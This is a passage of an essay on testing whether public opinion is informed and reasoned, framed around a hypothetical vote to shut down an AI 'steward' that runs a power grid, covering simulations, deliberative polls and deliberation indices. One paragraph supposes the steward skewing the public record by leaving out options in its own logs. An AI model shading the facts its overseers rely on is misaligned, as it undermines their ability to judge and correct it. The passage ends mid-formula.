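Simulation keeps everyone in the poll and estimates what each person would say if they knew more. Larry Bartels used it in *Uninformed Votes*, a 1996 study of American presidential elections, and Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied it to opinions about policy. The analyst starts with a survey that records people's opinions, knowledge and circumstances, and fits an equation such as

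$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \Lambda\Big(\alpha + \beta K_i + \sum_j \gamma_j D_{ij} + \sum_j \delta_j K_i D_{ij}\Big)$$

Here y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if person i wants the steward shut down, K<sub>i</sub> is that person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and the D<sub>ij</sub> are characteristics such as age, income and region. The function Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The δ terms let knowledge affect different kinds of people differently. The analyst then sets everyone's knowledge to 1, leaves their other characteristics alone, and averages the new probabilities:

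$$\hat{P}_{\text{informed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Lambda\Big(\alpha + \beta + \sum_j (\gamma_j + \delta_j) D_{ij}\Big)$$

Researchers call the gap between this figure and the actual result the information effect.

Suppose the body surveys 1,000 people, half from the city and half from the countryside, where the steward cuts the power first in a shortage. To keep the arithmetic simple, people are either informed or not. The results (invented) are these:

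| | People | Want a shutdown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, informed | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| City, uninformed | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Countryside, informed | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Countryside, uninformed | 400 | 345 | 86% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

If the body counted only the informed, it would find 195 out of 400 in favour, or 49%, and reject the demand. But three-quarters of the informed are city people, who have less to lose. The simulation corrects for this by applying the 40% support among informed city people to all 500 city people, and the 75% support among informed country people to all 500 country people. That makes 200 plus 375 in favour out of 1,000, or 57.5%. A smaller majority remains because country people have a reason to object that more knowledge doesn't remove.

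Information effects can be large for individuals but smaller for the public as a whole. *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels's later summary of the 1996 study, reports that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and those they would have made by tossing coins. Many of these errors cancelled out. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Bartels found that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. In a 2003 book, Althaus found an average shift of 6.5 points across a wide range of survey questions. A demand with 70% support would usually keep its majority after a shift of that size, but one with 53% might not.

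Ahlstrom-Vij ran the simulation on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey of 2,194 people. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* proposes deciding elections by simulated results like this, with long interviews replacing the ballot. On this view, people's real preferences are the ones they would have if informed, which is why they regret choices based on false beliefs.

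The paper considers a case close to the steward's, in which most people would reject a protest movement's demands if they were informed. It suggests that the protesters could accept the result because the interviews would make them feel heard. That seems optimistic for a country in which 70% want the steward off and officials cite a regression to tell them that they don't really want this, as Yudkowsky's politician does with Fred.

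### What the simulation can't separate

The method uses informed people's views to estimate what similar but uninformed people would think if they learned more. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. The informed city people in the example may have learned about the grid because they like technology, in which case teaching their neighbours about it wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same views.

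If half of each gap in the table comes from differences like this, informing the 200 uninformed city people would reduce their support from 80% to 60%, not 40%. The same adjustment in the countryside brings the simulated total to about 64%. If the override rule required 60%, whether the demand passed would depend on an assumption that nobody can check with this survey. The philosopher David Estlund objects more broadly that citizens could reasonably suspect hidden biases in any group singled out as knowledgeable.

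Following the same people over time offers a better test. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon compared Americans who became better informed during an election campaign with otherwise similar people who didn't. The two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but they voted no differently on election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted. Sekhon thinks that in established democracies, campaigns and parties give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as if they had paid attention. The blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) reported that an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* also challenged the conventional view of political information.

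A week after the blackout, people would have had little time to hear from parties and groups they trust, so they would be closer to the people Sekhon studied as they were in September than as they were in November. A quiz taken then may show a gap between informed and uninformed people that a month of public argument would close.

Sekhon also distinguishes between how Jane would vote if she were better informed and who would win if everybody were. A researcher can approach the first question by finding someone like Jane who did learn more. Nobody knows how to answer the second from data, because candidates, journalists and the steward's operators would behave differently if everybody were better informed. For example, if every citizen had understood the backup generators, someone might have had them repaired before January.

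More information doesn't always help. Panish (2025), in *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, found that among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information had less consistent and less stable opinions. Technical issues accounted for the pattern. These correlations don't prove that information confused anyone, but they may be relevant to decisions about running a power grid, which is among the most technical public issues.

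### Informing people before asking

A pollster can avoid some of this guesswork by giving people the facts before asking their opinion. *Before and After* (Duffy and Cole, 2005) describes a British survey that asked for opinions on subjects such as the health service and then set a short quiz. The pollsters gave people the right answers and asked whether these changed their minds. About a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their views. People trusted figures from the government somewhat less, so a correct fact may have little effect if it comes from the steward's operator.

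The Choice Questionnaire is more thorough. Willem Saris, Peter Neijens and Jan de Ridder built it for a Dutch national debate on energy policy in the early 1980s. For each option, such as a way of generating the country's electricity, respondents read what experts expect to happen. They mark each consequence as an advantage or a disadvantage, rate its size with a number, and can add up the numbers before choosing. They don't have to choose the option with the best total, but researchers can investigate mismatches between totals and choices.

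Dutch researchers later used a similar questionnaire to study carbon capture and storage. Marjolein de Best-Waldhober and colleagues reported in 2009 that many people who knew almost nothing about the technology still gave opinions on it in an ordinary survey, and that small amounts of information could change those opinions. People are likely to know just as little about how an AI steward works.

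*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports an online survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, conducted in July and August 2025. Respondents first read a briefing on AI's benefits and risks. They then considered a proposal to require new AI programs to pass government-approved tests before making decisions that significantly affect people, such as how to allocate electricity during a shortage. They read ten arguments one at a time and rated how convincing each was.

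| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Acting before there is clear evidence of a problem slows innovation and raises prices | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to get to market first | 84% | Industry can set safety standards faster | 64% |
| Errors have already done irreversible harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | Companies are already liable for harm | 62% |
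| Companies have used AI to exploit customers | 82% | Harming customers is bad for business | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups unfairly | 77% | Officials would build their own biases into the tests | 69% |

In the end, 79% supported the proposal and 20% opposed it. Respondents also supported audits of AI programs already in use (78%), labels on deepfakes (80%) and a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision (74%).

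Most people found every one of the ten arguments convincing, so many must have seen merit on both sides. They might have been weighing the arguments fairly, or they might have been in the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey puts forward.

The Program for Public Consultation didn't ask people about the proposals before briefing them, or put the same questions to a comparison group that wasn't briefed, so its results can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. The survey asked respondents how much they had read or heard about AI but didn't test what they had learned. Everyone read the same briefing, yet support for testing was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those who hadn't gone beyond high school, so people brought different knowledge or values to it.

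*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) provides the comparison that the Maryland survey lacks. It uses the same respondents for a simulation and for a deliberative poll, where participants usually learn a good deal. Political awareness had a strong effect on opinion under both methods. This makes it harder to dismiss information effects as a product of the regression, though people in a deliberative poll do more than read facts.

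### Holding to a view when it costs something

One argument against testing in the Maryland survey was that companies would pass the cost on to consumers, but respondents weren't told how much they might pay. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich thought the real test of an opinion was whether people accepted such costs. In *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), he argued that experts put too much weight on how much people know. He thought an opinion became a judgment when people understood its consequences and accepted responsibility for them. One of his examples was restricting imports to protect American jobs, which was popular until pollsters mentioned higher prices and less choice.

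Yankelovich believed that people first become aware of a problem, then go through a period of wishful thinking before they face the trade-offs, and that this can take years. A week after the blackout, many people may want the steward gone and the lights on. The certifying body could test this with questions like these (the figures are invented):

- For people who want a shutdown: "If the steward stops, engineers expect evening power cuts for one household in ten until April. Would you still want it shut down?"
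- For the same people: "Restarting the steward would take two years. Would you still shut it down before the accident inquiry reports?"
- For people who want to keep the steward: "In the next few years, the steward may again cut off a hospital to save the rest of the grid. Would you still want it to carry on?"

Keeping the steward has drawbacks too, so a body that questioned only the steward's opponents would make their opinion look weaker than that of its supporters. The body should also randomly vary the severity of the drawback it describes, to learn roughly where support drops. If 65% would accept power cuts for one household in ten but only 45% would accept them for one in three, majority support for the demand depends on which forecast is right.

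Someone who supports a shutdown if one household in ten would lose power, but not if one in three would, may have thought carefully and set a limit, so changing their answer doesn't necessarily mean they failed the test. The worrying case is someone who had never imagined that a shutdown would cause power cuts. To find such people, the body has to ask what they expect to happen before it describes any harm.

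### Who chooses the facts

Whoever writes the quiz can influence who passes it. A question about how many homes kept their power will favor the steward's supporters, while one about how many warnings the hospital sent will favor its opponents. The essay *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* suggests a way to limit this bias. When well-informed people clearly disagree about what a policy would do, supporting or opposing it shouldn't in itself count as a sign of ignorance. Following this rule would keep disputed facts about the steward out of the quiz.

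The disputed facts may be the ones that matter most. Everyone agrees that thirty patients died, but engineers may disagree about whether human operators would have saved them, and for many people the whole decision depends on that. If the body tested people only on agreed facts, it would test only what is easy to mark. It could still ask whether they know that experts disagree.

People may not always need to know how the steward works. Someone can reasonably stop taking a drug that makes them ill without understanding its chemistry. But suppose the steward cut the power because of a faulty sensor that engineers have since replaced. A person who knows only that patients died will overestimate the chance of another power cut, and needs to know something about the system to correct that mistake.

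Ahlstrom-Vij's standard is that a person knows enough if knowing more wouldn't change their choice. To test this, the body could brief one random group on the effects of keeping or stopping the steward, and another on those effects and on how the steward makes decisions. If support for a shutdown is about the same in both groups, the public can probably decide without the technical material.

Stricter definitions require more knowledge than any briefing can give. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* discusses Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences". People have lived with the steward, and the older ones remember the grid before it, but nobody has lived through a shutdown.

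The problem is harder if the steward is the main source of the facts. Wihbey (2024) warns in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that AI systems may increasingly shape what people believe to be true and worth their attention. The steward's logs may be the only full record of why it cut the power that night. If the body takes its correct answers from those logs, a citizen who doubts them gets a lower score, and a simulation that sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum moves the whole public towards the steward's version of events. The steward could cause this without lying or trying to persuade anyone, by leaving out a cheaper option that it didn't try.

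The body would need evidence that the steward doesn't control, such as hospital records, readings from separate meters on the power lines, and engineers' inspections of the equipment. Where no such evidence exists, "nobody outside the system knows" should count as a correct answer.

### Options that nobody can explain

Independent evidence won't help if people can't understand what it shows. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want. A fungus begins to kill the colonies. In one version, the humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants die. In another, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies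 still collapse.

These ants might well demand an override. They would see humans taking their nestmates away and, given what they know, would have good reason to want it stopped. They could pass a quiz on everything they could observe, but no briefing could give them the missing fact, because ants have no concept of infection.

In a later version, the humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such options would no longer be the same creatures. Simulated informed opinion has a milder form of the same weakness. The method estimates how knowledge changes opinion from the best-informed people in the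 survey. If none of them understands the steward's options, setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum only simulates a public that knows as much as those people do.

The analogy applies to an AI as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer also considers AI that is only somewhat beyond the most talented humans, whose decisions people could still usefully judge with a lot of effort and help. A steward that runs a grid and some hospitals could well be that kind of AI. People can understand that it sacrificed one district to save the others, and ask why it chose the district with the hospital.

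## Do reasons support the answer and change it?

Someone who asks why the steward cut off the district with the hospital may be ready to change their mind, or may only want arguments for the view they already hold. A quiz can't distinguish them, because both may know the facts. They differ in reason-responsiveness, meaning what they do with the facts. Researchers look for it in what people say and in how well their choice of policy fits their other beliefs.

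### Counting the reasons people can give

In 2002, Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir introduced a simple measure called argument repertoire. An interviewer asks people for the reasons behind their opinion, then for the reasons someone on the other side might have. Coders discard anything irrelevant and count the rest. Suppose a woman wants the steward shut down because it let patients die and because nobody can question it. She adds that others might keep it because blackouts were more common before it came, so she scores three. In the original American study, people with higher scores were more likely to join online political discussions, and taking part raised scores.

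Hino's *Measuring the Quality of Deliberation Within* describes a similar survey in Japan. Respondents received full information about nuclear power plants, gave an opinion, and then listed their own reasons and the reasons they thought other people had.

Asking for the other side's reasons makes it harder to score well by repeating a campaign's leaflet. But listing reasons doesn't show that any of them influenced the person's answer. A skilled debater who made up his mind about the steward in ten seconds could still get a high score. Campaigners could also circulate lists of reasons for both sides as easily as they could circulate quiz answers.

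### Grading a discussion

Another approach is to grade what people say to each other. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which takes its standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people should settle what to do by giving and criticising reasons without coercion. Coders pick out every speech in a transcript that contains a demand and grade how well the speaker justifies it.

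| Code | What the speaker offers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | "Shut it down." |
| 1 | A reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration | "Shut it down. My neighbour was in that hospital." |
| 2 | One complete justification | "Shut it down, because it puts the grid before hospitals and so will cut one off again in the next shortage." |
| 3 | Two or more complete justifications | The same, plus "and engineers can switch off factories first, so patients would be safer with them." |

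Coders also record whether the speaker was interrupted, whether they appealed to the common good or to one group's interests, how much respect they showed for other groups, demands and counterarguments, and whether they sought a compromise.

Two of the index's designers tested it on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons, which contained 56 speeches with a demand. Working separately, they agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or about 91%, but they agreed on the level of justification for only 73% of the speeches. They then discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and a certifying body would need several coders who did the same.

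The justification code measures an argument's form, not its truth. A speaker who claims that the steward takes orders from a foreign army, and will therefore strike again, has given a complete justification even if the claim is false. Steenbergen and colleagues also left out sincerity, because coders can't observe what a speaker thinks. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substance of arguments and sincerity among the things the index doesn't measure. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, warns that people can hold a respectful, well-run discussion and reason no better at the end.

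### Who argued well at EuroPolis

In May 2009, a random sample of 348 people from across the European Union met in Brussels for EuroPolis, a three-day deliberative poll on immigration and climate change. Interpreters translated the discussions live. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) coded 944 speeches on immigration from 13 of the 25 discussion groups. They used an updated DQI that also recorded questions and personal stories. They graded each person on their best moment, so meeting a standard once was enough.

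Even by this generous rule, an average participant had only a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification (code 3) and about a 50% chance of showing explicit respect for another participant's argument. Almost 28% of participants did both, and 10% met all six standards. They did better than some psychologists had suggested in arguing that ordinary citizens offer little more than short, unsupported statements. But an override rule that required all six standards would disqualify nine in ten participants, even though they had spent three days on the subject.

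The skill was also unevenly spread. Working-class participants from Southern, Central and Eastern Europe scored lower than everyone else, and none of those from Central and Eastern Europe gave a sophisticated justification during the discussion. Gerber and colleagues suspect that inexperience with European affairs explains this better than culture does. They found no difference by gender or years of education.

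There was weaker evidence that people who saw immigration as a more serious problem argued slightly less well. If the same is true when people argue about the steward, the woman whose father depends on a ventilator may get a lower grade than a stranger with nothing at stake. A DQI pass mark would then count against the people the steward's decisions affect most.

### Whether arguments changed opinions

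Gerber and colleagues compared the groups and found that members' views on immigration changed more in groups where speakers justified their positions better. The quality of justification didn't predict which way views moved, which makes sense because there can be good arguments on both sides. People also didn't drift towards their group's original average. The most skilled deliberators changed their views about as much as everyone else, and their starting opinions had no detectable effect on others' final opinions.

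We would expect this result if arguments changed people's views. But there were only 13 groups, and nobody assigned good arguments to some and bad ones to others. Open-minded groups might both argue better and change their views more.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, had far more talk to analyse: 6,232 statements by 617 people in 116 small groups. These came from an online deliberative poll held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, on subjects such as ranked-choice voting and a wealth tax. An AI model coded whether each statement opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). It also rated from 1 to 5 how well the speaker justified the point and how new the point was. The researchers then estimated how a group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed with the talk:

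$$\text{opinion change} = 1.60\,S + 0.47\,(S \times J) + \text{other terms}$$

S is the average support that speakers in the group expressed, J is their average justification score, and both are measured relative to the mean across groups. The other terms include the group's starting opinion, the topic and the amount of talk. In a group with an average justification score, one extra point of expressed support went with a rise of 1.6 points in support for the proposal. In a group that scored one point above average on justification, the rise was about 2.1 points. New arguments made no detectable difference.

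The same pattern appeared among people who hadn't spoken on the topic, on average 28% of each group. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise only because people who had already changed their minds said so. But the event had no control group, so it can't show that the arguments caused the change.

Goyal and colleagues had the model rate justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point. Under the original DQI, a speaker who offers only an illustration scores 1. A story about one patient's death could therefore count as a strong justification under the first measure and a weak one under the second. This means the result is consistent with the public responding to reasons, but also with it responding to vivid stories. At EuroPolis, people who gave sophisticated justifications were also more likely to tell stories, so the two may often occur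 together.

A certifying body could test this more directly by asking people for their main reason and then telling some of them something that weakens one of those reasons. Suppose the accident inquiry finds that a faulty sensor caused the blackout and that engineers have replaced it, and the body tells a random half of its sample. People who wanted a shutdown because they feared another blackout now have less reason to want one, while people who object on principle to rule by machines have as much reason as before. If support for a shutdown falls only among those who feared another blackout, their opinion depended on the reason they gave. If it falls in neither group, they may not believe the inquiry, or the stated reason may never have mattered much.

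### Whether people changed places

Goyal and colleagues also propose a measure called opinion mixing, which is how much the order of participants, from strongest to weakest supporter of a proposal, changes during a discussion. For each pair of participants, the analyst checks who supported the proposal more strongly before the discussion and who did afterwards. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It is 1 if no pair swapped and about 0 if the later answers are random.

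They applied it to two larger online polls run with the company Meta, one in 2022 on the virtual worlds of the "metaverse" and one in 2023 on generative AI. In both, a control group answered the surveys without any briefing or discussion. Converting the median τ into the share of pairs that swapped gives these figures:

| Poll | People who discussed | τ after discussion | Pairs that swapped | τ in control group | Pairs that swapped |
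|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | 6,342 | 0.248 | 38% | 0.296 | 35% |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,529 | 0.327 | 34% | 0.385 | 31% |

Discussion increased mixing on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. The effect is consistent but small. More than thirty pairs in every hundred swapped without discussion, and discussion added about three more. The high rate of swapping without discussion is more evidence that survey answers are unsteady.

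Like the correlations in a panel survey, τ isn't affected by a shift that everyone shares, so mixing can help distinguish a shared swing in mood from individual changes of mind. Mixing can't show that the changes were reasonable, because random answers also produce plenty of it. A good reason that persuades everyone equally produces no mixing.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares people's reasons with their choices across a whole group, whereas the measures so far assess talk or changes of opinion. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people who understand an issue in the same way should disagree about what to do only as much as they disagree about the considerations behind it (the relevant facts, values and beliefs).

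One of their cases was a citizens' jury on a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Far North Queensland, Australia. The considerations included "Everyone in Queensland is better off for having a road like the Bloomfield Track". The options ranged from sealing the track with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a short list of policy options, usually fewer than ten.
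2. For each pair of participants, the analyst calculates the correlation between their ratings of the statements, x, and the correlation between their rankings of the options, y. A value of 1 means that the two put everything in the same order, and −1 means that they put it in opposite orders.
3. If x equals y, the pair is perfectly consistent. Otherwise, its distance from consistency is d = |x − y|/√2, which is how far the point (x, y) lies from the diagonal line on a graph.
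4. The analyst averages the distances over all pairs and rescales the result.

Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, writes the original scaling formula with a constant λ for the largest average distance in theory. Setting λ to 1/√2 gives the simpler version that Flechtner used to score groups of AI models:

$$\mathrm{DRI} = \frac{\lambda - 2\bar d}{\lambda} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |x - y|$$

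A group scores 1 if every pair of members is perfectly consistent, and most real groups score between 0 and 1. The index measures consistency rather than agreement, so two people who disagree about every consideration and option are as consistent as two people who agree about them all.

### Four people and a steward

Suppose four people rate 30 statements about the steward and rank four options. Ruth ranks shutting it down first, then replacing it with engineers, then suspending it, then letting it carry on. Omar has the same order except that he puts replacement first. Karl's order is the reverse of Ruth's. Nina shares most of Ruth's worries about the steward, but her party supports it, and she ranks the options the same way Karl does.

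After a weekend of discussion, Nina decides that her ranking doesn't fit what she believes. She now ranks suspending the steward first, then replacing it, shutting it down, and carrying on. Nobody else changes anything. With four options, the correlation between two rankings is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank, so the values of y below follow from the rankings. The values of x are invented.

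| Pair | x | y before | Gap before | y after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ruth and Karl | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Omar and Karl | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ruth and Nina | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Omar and Nina | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Karl and Nina | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | | | 0.85 | | 0.25 |

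The DRI rises from 1 − 2 × 0.85 = −0.70 to 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. Ruth and Karl still want opposite things, but everyone's choice now roughly matches their reasons.

### What the index has found

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI before and after 19 forums in Western countries, 17 of them made up of ordinary citizens. They had usable answers from 387 of the 722 people who took part. The score rose in 16 of the 19, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average.

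The Queensland jury changed far more, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members had agreed on many of the considerations from the start, but their preferred options didn't reflect this. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners, which had divided people into camps. When the members discussed the road, their choices came to match the views they already shared, much as Nina's did.

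In Uppsala Speaks, a Swedish study, a control group took the survey at the same times as two groups that deliberated. Scores improved in both deliberating groups but not in the control group, so answering the questions twice can't explain the rise. The facts people learn in a forum might explain part of it, and Niemeyer and colleagues concede that the effect of information is hard to separate from that of discussion.

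The more successful of the two Uppsala groups began with group building, which included working out its own rules for the discussion. Across the 19 forums, group building mattered more than any other design feature, especially when the issue was complex. Adding days of discussion didn't by itself raise scores.

### When the result will be binding

Niemeyer and colleagues found that whether people reason better when their conclusion will decide policy depends on the issue. On simple issues, forums with more influence over the decision tended to score higher. On complex issues, they appeared to score lower, though only the difference between the most and least influential forums was statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that people with power are tempted to stop weighing considerations and start manoeuvring for the result they want.

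In one climate forum, the firmest sceptics began to act strategically when decision-makers were present, and left once they saw they would lose. The DRI of the remaining participants then improved. A certifying body that looked only at the final score would have rated the forum more highly because its dissenters had left.

Researchers have since added three Swiss forums, which brings the total to 22 forums and 427 people. The DRI rose significantly in 14 of them. It rose by an amount that could be chance in five and fell in three, one of them significantly. Comparing the forums' features suggests two routes to a clear improvement and two to none:

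| Who took part | Conditions | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | Simple issue, real influence over the decision | Yes |
| Ordinary citizens | Long forum, group building, no vote, little influence | Yes |
| People with a direct stake | Real influence over the decision | No |
| Any | Short forum with a vote, no group building, little influence | No |

In Valsamoggia, in Italy, an improvised vote in a short forum pushed participants into fixed positions and cut the exchange of reasons short.

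A forum on the steward would face most of the unfavourable conditions. The issue is technical and national in scale, everyone depends on the grid, and the override rule would make the result binding. There is little evidence for each condition, since only two of the 22 forums consisted of people with a direct stake, such as landowners and members of patient groups. None of the forums combined group building with a vote, so nobody knows whether group building would protect a forum that had to end in a vote. The body could ask a forum to report its reasons and leave the vote to the wider public, but the forum's members would still know that their answers might decide whether the vote counted.

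### Coherent and wrong

A group can get a perfect DRI score when its members share a false belief. Suppose a false report convinces everyone in a forum that the steward killed the thirty patients on purpose, and they all rate the statements the same way and rank shutdown first. Every x and y is then 1, and so is the DRI.

Niemeyer and colleagues partly answer the concern that people are just conforming. If people conformed only on the options, their considerations would lag behind and the score would fall. If they conformed on both options and considerations, only the pairs who came to agree would look more consistent. But in forums such as Uppsala's, pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. A certifying body could run the same check unless everyone in the group agrees.

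The DRI also can't distinguish reasoning from rationalising. If Nina had instead kept Karl's ranking and adopted all of his answers to the 30 statements, her gaps with Ruth, Omar and Karl would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and the group's score would again be 0.50. But she would have changed her reasons to fit her choice, rather than changing her choice to fit her reasons as she did in the first version. To notice the difference, the body would have to look at which of her answers changed. Even then it couldn't be sure she was rationalising, because people sometimes do learn that their worries were mistaken.

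A sensible majority can score badly, too. In the earlier example, one group wanted a shutdown because the steward was at fault, and another because human engineers would be safer. The groups agree on the option but not on the reasons, so a pair with one person from each group looks inconsistent. Niemeyer and colleagues would see this as a failure to build a shared understanding. But people in a democracy often support the same policy for different reasons, and few would say this makes their votes less considered.

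The index also doesn't allow for one reason outweighing the rest. Two engineers might agree on 29 of the 30 statements and differ only on whether the steward's logs can be trusted. The one who thinks the logs are false could reasonably want the opposite policy from the one who trusts them. Their x would be close to 1 and their y could be −1, so they would look about as inconsistent as two people can be.

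### Who writes the statements

The calculation requires no outside view about which policy is right, but someone still has to choose the statements and options. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that these lists need to cover every participant's considerations and preferences. Perhaps Nina ranked the steward first because a friend at the power company had told her that the manual controls no longer work. If no statement mentions manual controls, her reason isn't recorded, and she looks like a party loyalist.

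The DRI also depends on how many options people rank. If people answered 30 statements and ranked five options at random, the average DRI would be about 0.1. With ten options it would be about 0.4, because correlations between random rankings are closer to zero when the list is longer, and two correlations near zero look consistent. A score of 0.4 could therefore be better than chance or no better, depending on the questionnaire, and nobody has set a pass mark for the DRI.

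Veri found a similar problem in simulations that correlated statements with options instead of comparing pairs of people. Random answers scored 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100, higher than the Queensland jury after it had deliberated. Veri's adjusted index gives less credit where both correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and none where both are zero. This brought the random scores down to 0.13 and −0.09. In five real Swiss forums it lowered scores by at most 0.09. (The adjusted formula as printed shrinks the distances in these cases, which would raise the DRI, although the scores that Veri reports go down as intended.)

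Umbelino and Veri's software package, *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, offers both versions of the index and a better safeguard. It shuffles the links between people's considerations and their preferences, 10,000 times by default, and counts how often a shuffled group scores at least as high as the real one. If that happens often, the real score could easily be due to chance. The test takes into account the questionnaire and the size of the group, but it would still pass the forum that believed a well-argued false report, as long as some members disagreed.

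Forums are also small, so one person can greatly affect the result. Before the discussion, Ruth, Omar and Karl would have scored 0.47 by themselves, but with Nina the group scored −0.70. In a jury of 12, each member belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs. A member who wanted to save the steward could lower the score by filling in the statements at random, without openly opposing the shutdown.

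## What opinion shifts in deliberative polls show

A jury of 12 is too small to represent a country. Deliberative polls survey several hundred randomly chosen people, so the certifying body could use one to estimate what share of the public would still want the steward shut down after learning about and discussing it. The political scientist James Fishkin invented the method. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) count more than 50 deliberations that his research centre had organised in person by 2017. They list another 54 with at least 100 participants held since then on an online platform built at Stanford.

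### From random sample to final questionnaire

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about an issue and then invite the people they have interviewed to take part.
2. Those who accept receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
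3. Participants meet, usually for a weekend, and discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators encourage quiet people, restrain talkative ones and make sure that each group covers all the major arguments.
4. The groups put questions to panels of experts and policymakers with opposing views.
5. Participants privately answer the original questions again. Nobody asks them to reach an agreement.

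Organisers conduct the first interview before inviting people to take part, because people who know they will take part start to follow the news more closely and talk to their families about the issue. In a Danish poll held before the country's 2000 referendum on the euro, organisers also tested participants when they arrived. In the weeks before the event, supporters and opponents of the euro had each learned more of the facts that suited their own side. Over the weekend, each side learned facts it had been missing. If an override rule only made the public wait a month before certification, people might learn only the facts that suited them.

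Fishkin claims that the final answers show what the whole public would think under good conditions. He and Luskin define good conditions as discussion in which the facts are reasonably accurate, all widely held views get attention, and people answer arguments with counterarguments, listen respectfully, and judge arguments on their merits.

The wider public may decide differently from the participants in a deliberative poll. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, participants' support for the proposal rose by 16 points. The share who knew that the prime minister could remove the proposed president at any time, subject to later approval by the House of Representatives, rose from 16% to 73%. Two weeks later, Australians voted against the republic.

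### Separating deliberation from everything else

Suppose the body interviews 400 people a week after the blackout, brings them together a month later and then asks the same questions again. It also surveys another 400 randomly chosen people at both times without inviting them to deliberate. This control group shows how opinion would have changed anyway. The results (invented) are these:

| | Participants | Control group |
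|---|---|---|
| Wanted a shutdown before | 70% | 70% |
| Stopped wanting one | 26% | 17% |
| Started wanting one | 8% | 10% |
| Wanted a shutdown after | 52% | 63% |
| Net change | −18 points | −7 points |
| Gross change | 34% | 27% |

Net change is the difference between the two totals, and gross change is the share of people who switched in either direction. To find the effect of deliberation, the body subtracts the control group's net change from the participants' net change:

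$$E = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) = (52 - 70) - (63 - 70) = -11$$

Support would have fallen by 7 points without deliberation, perhaps because the shock wore off. Deliberation accounts for the other 11 points of the decline. The poll's estimate of what the public would think is still 52%, since that figure includes both declines.

The gross change among participants also needs to be compared with the change in the control group. More than a quarter of the control group changed their answers without being briefed, so a large part of the switching among participants may be the usual inconsistency in how people answer surveys.

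The margin of error depends on how many people switch. If g is the gross change and d the net change, both written as proportions, and n is the number of people in each group, the 95% margin is

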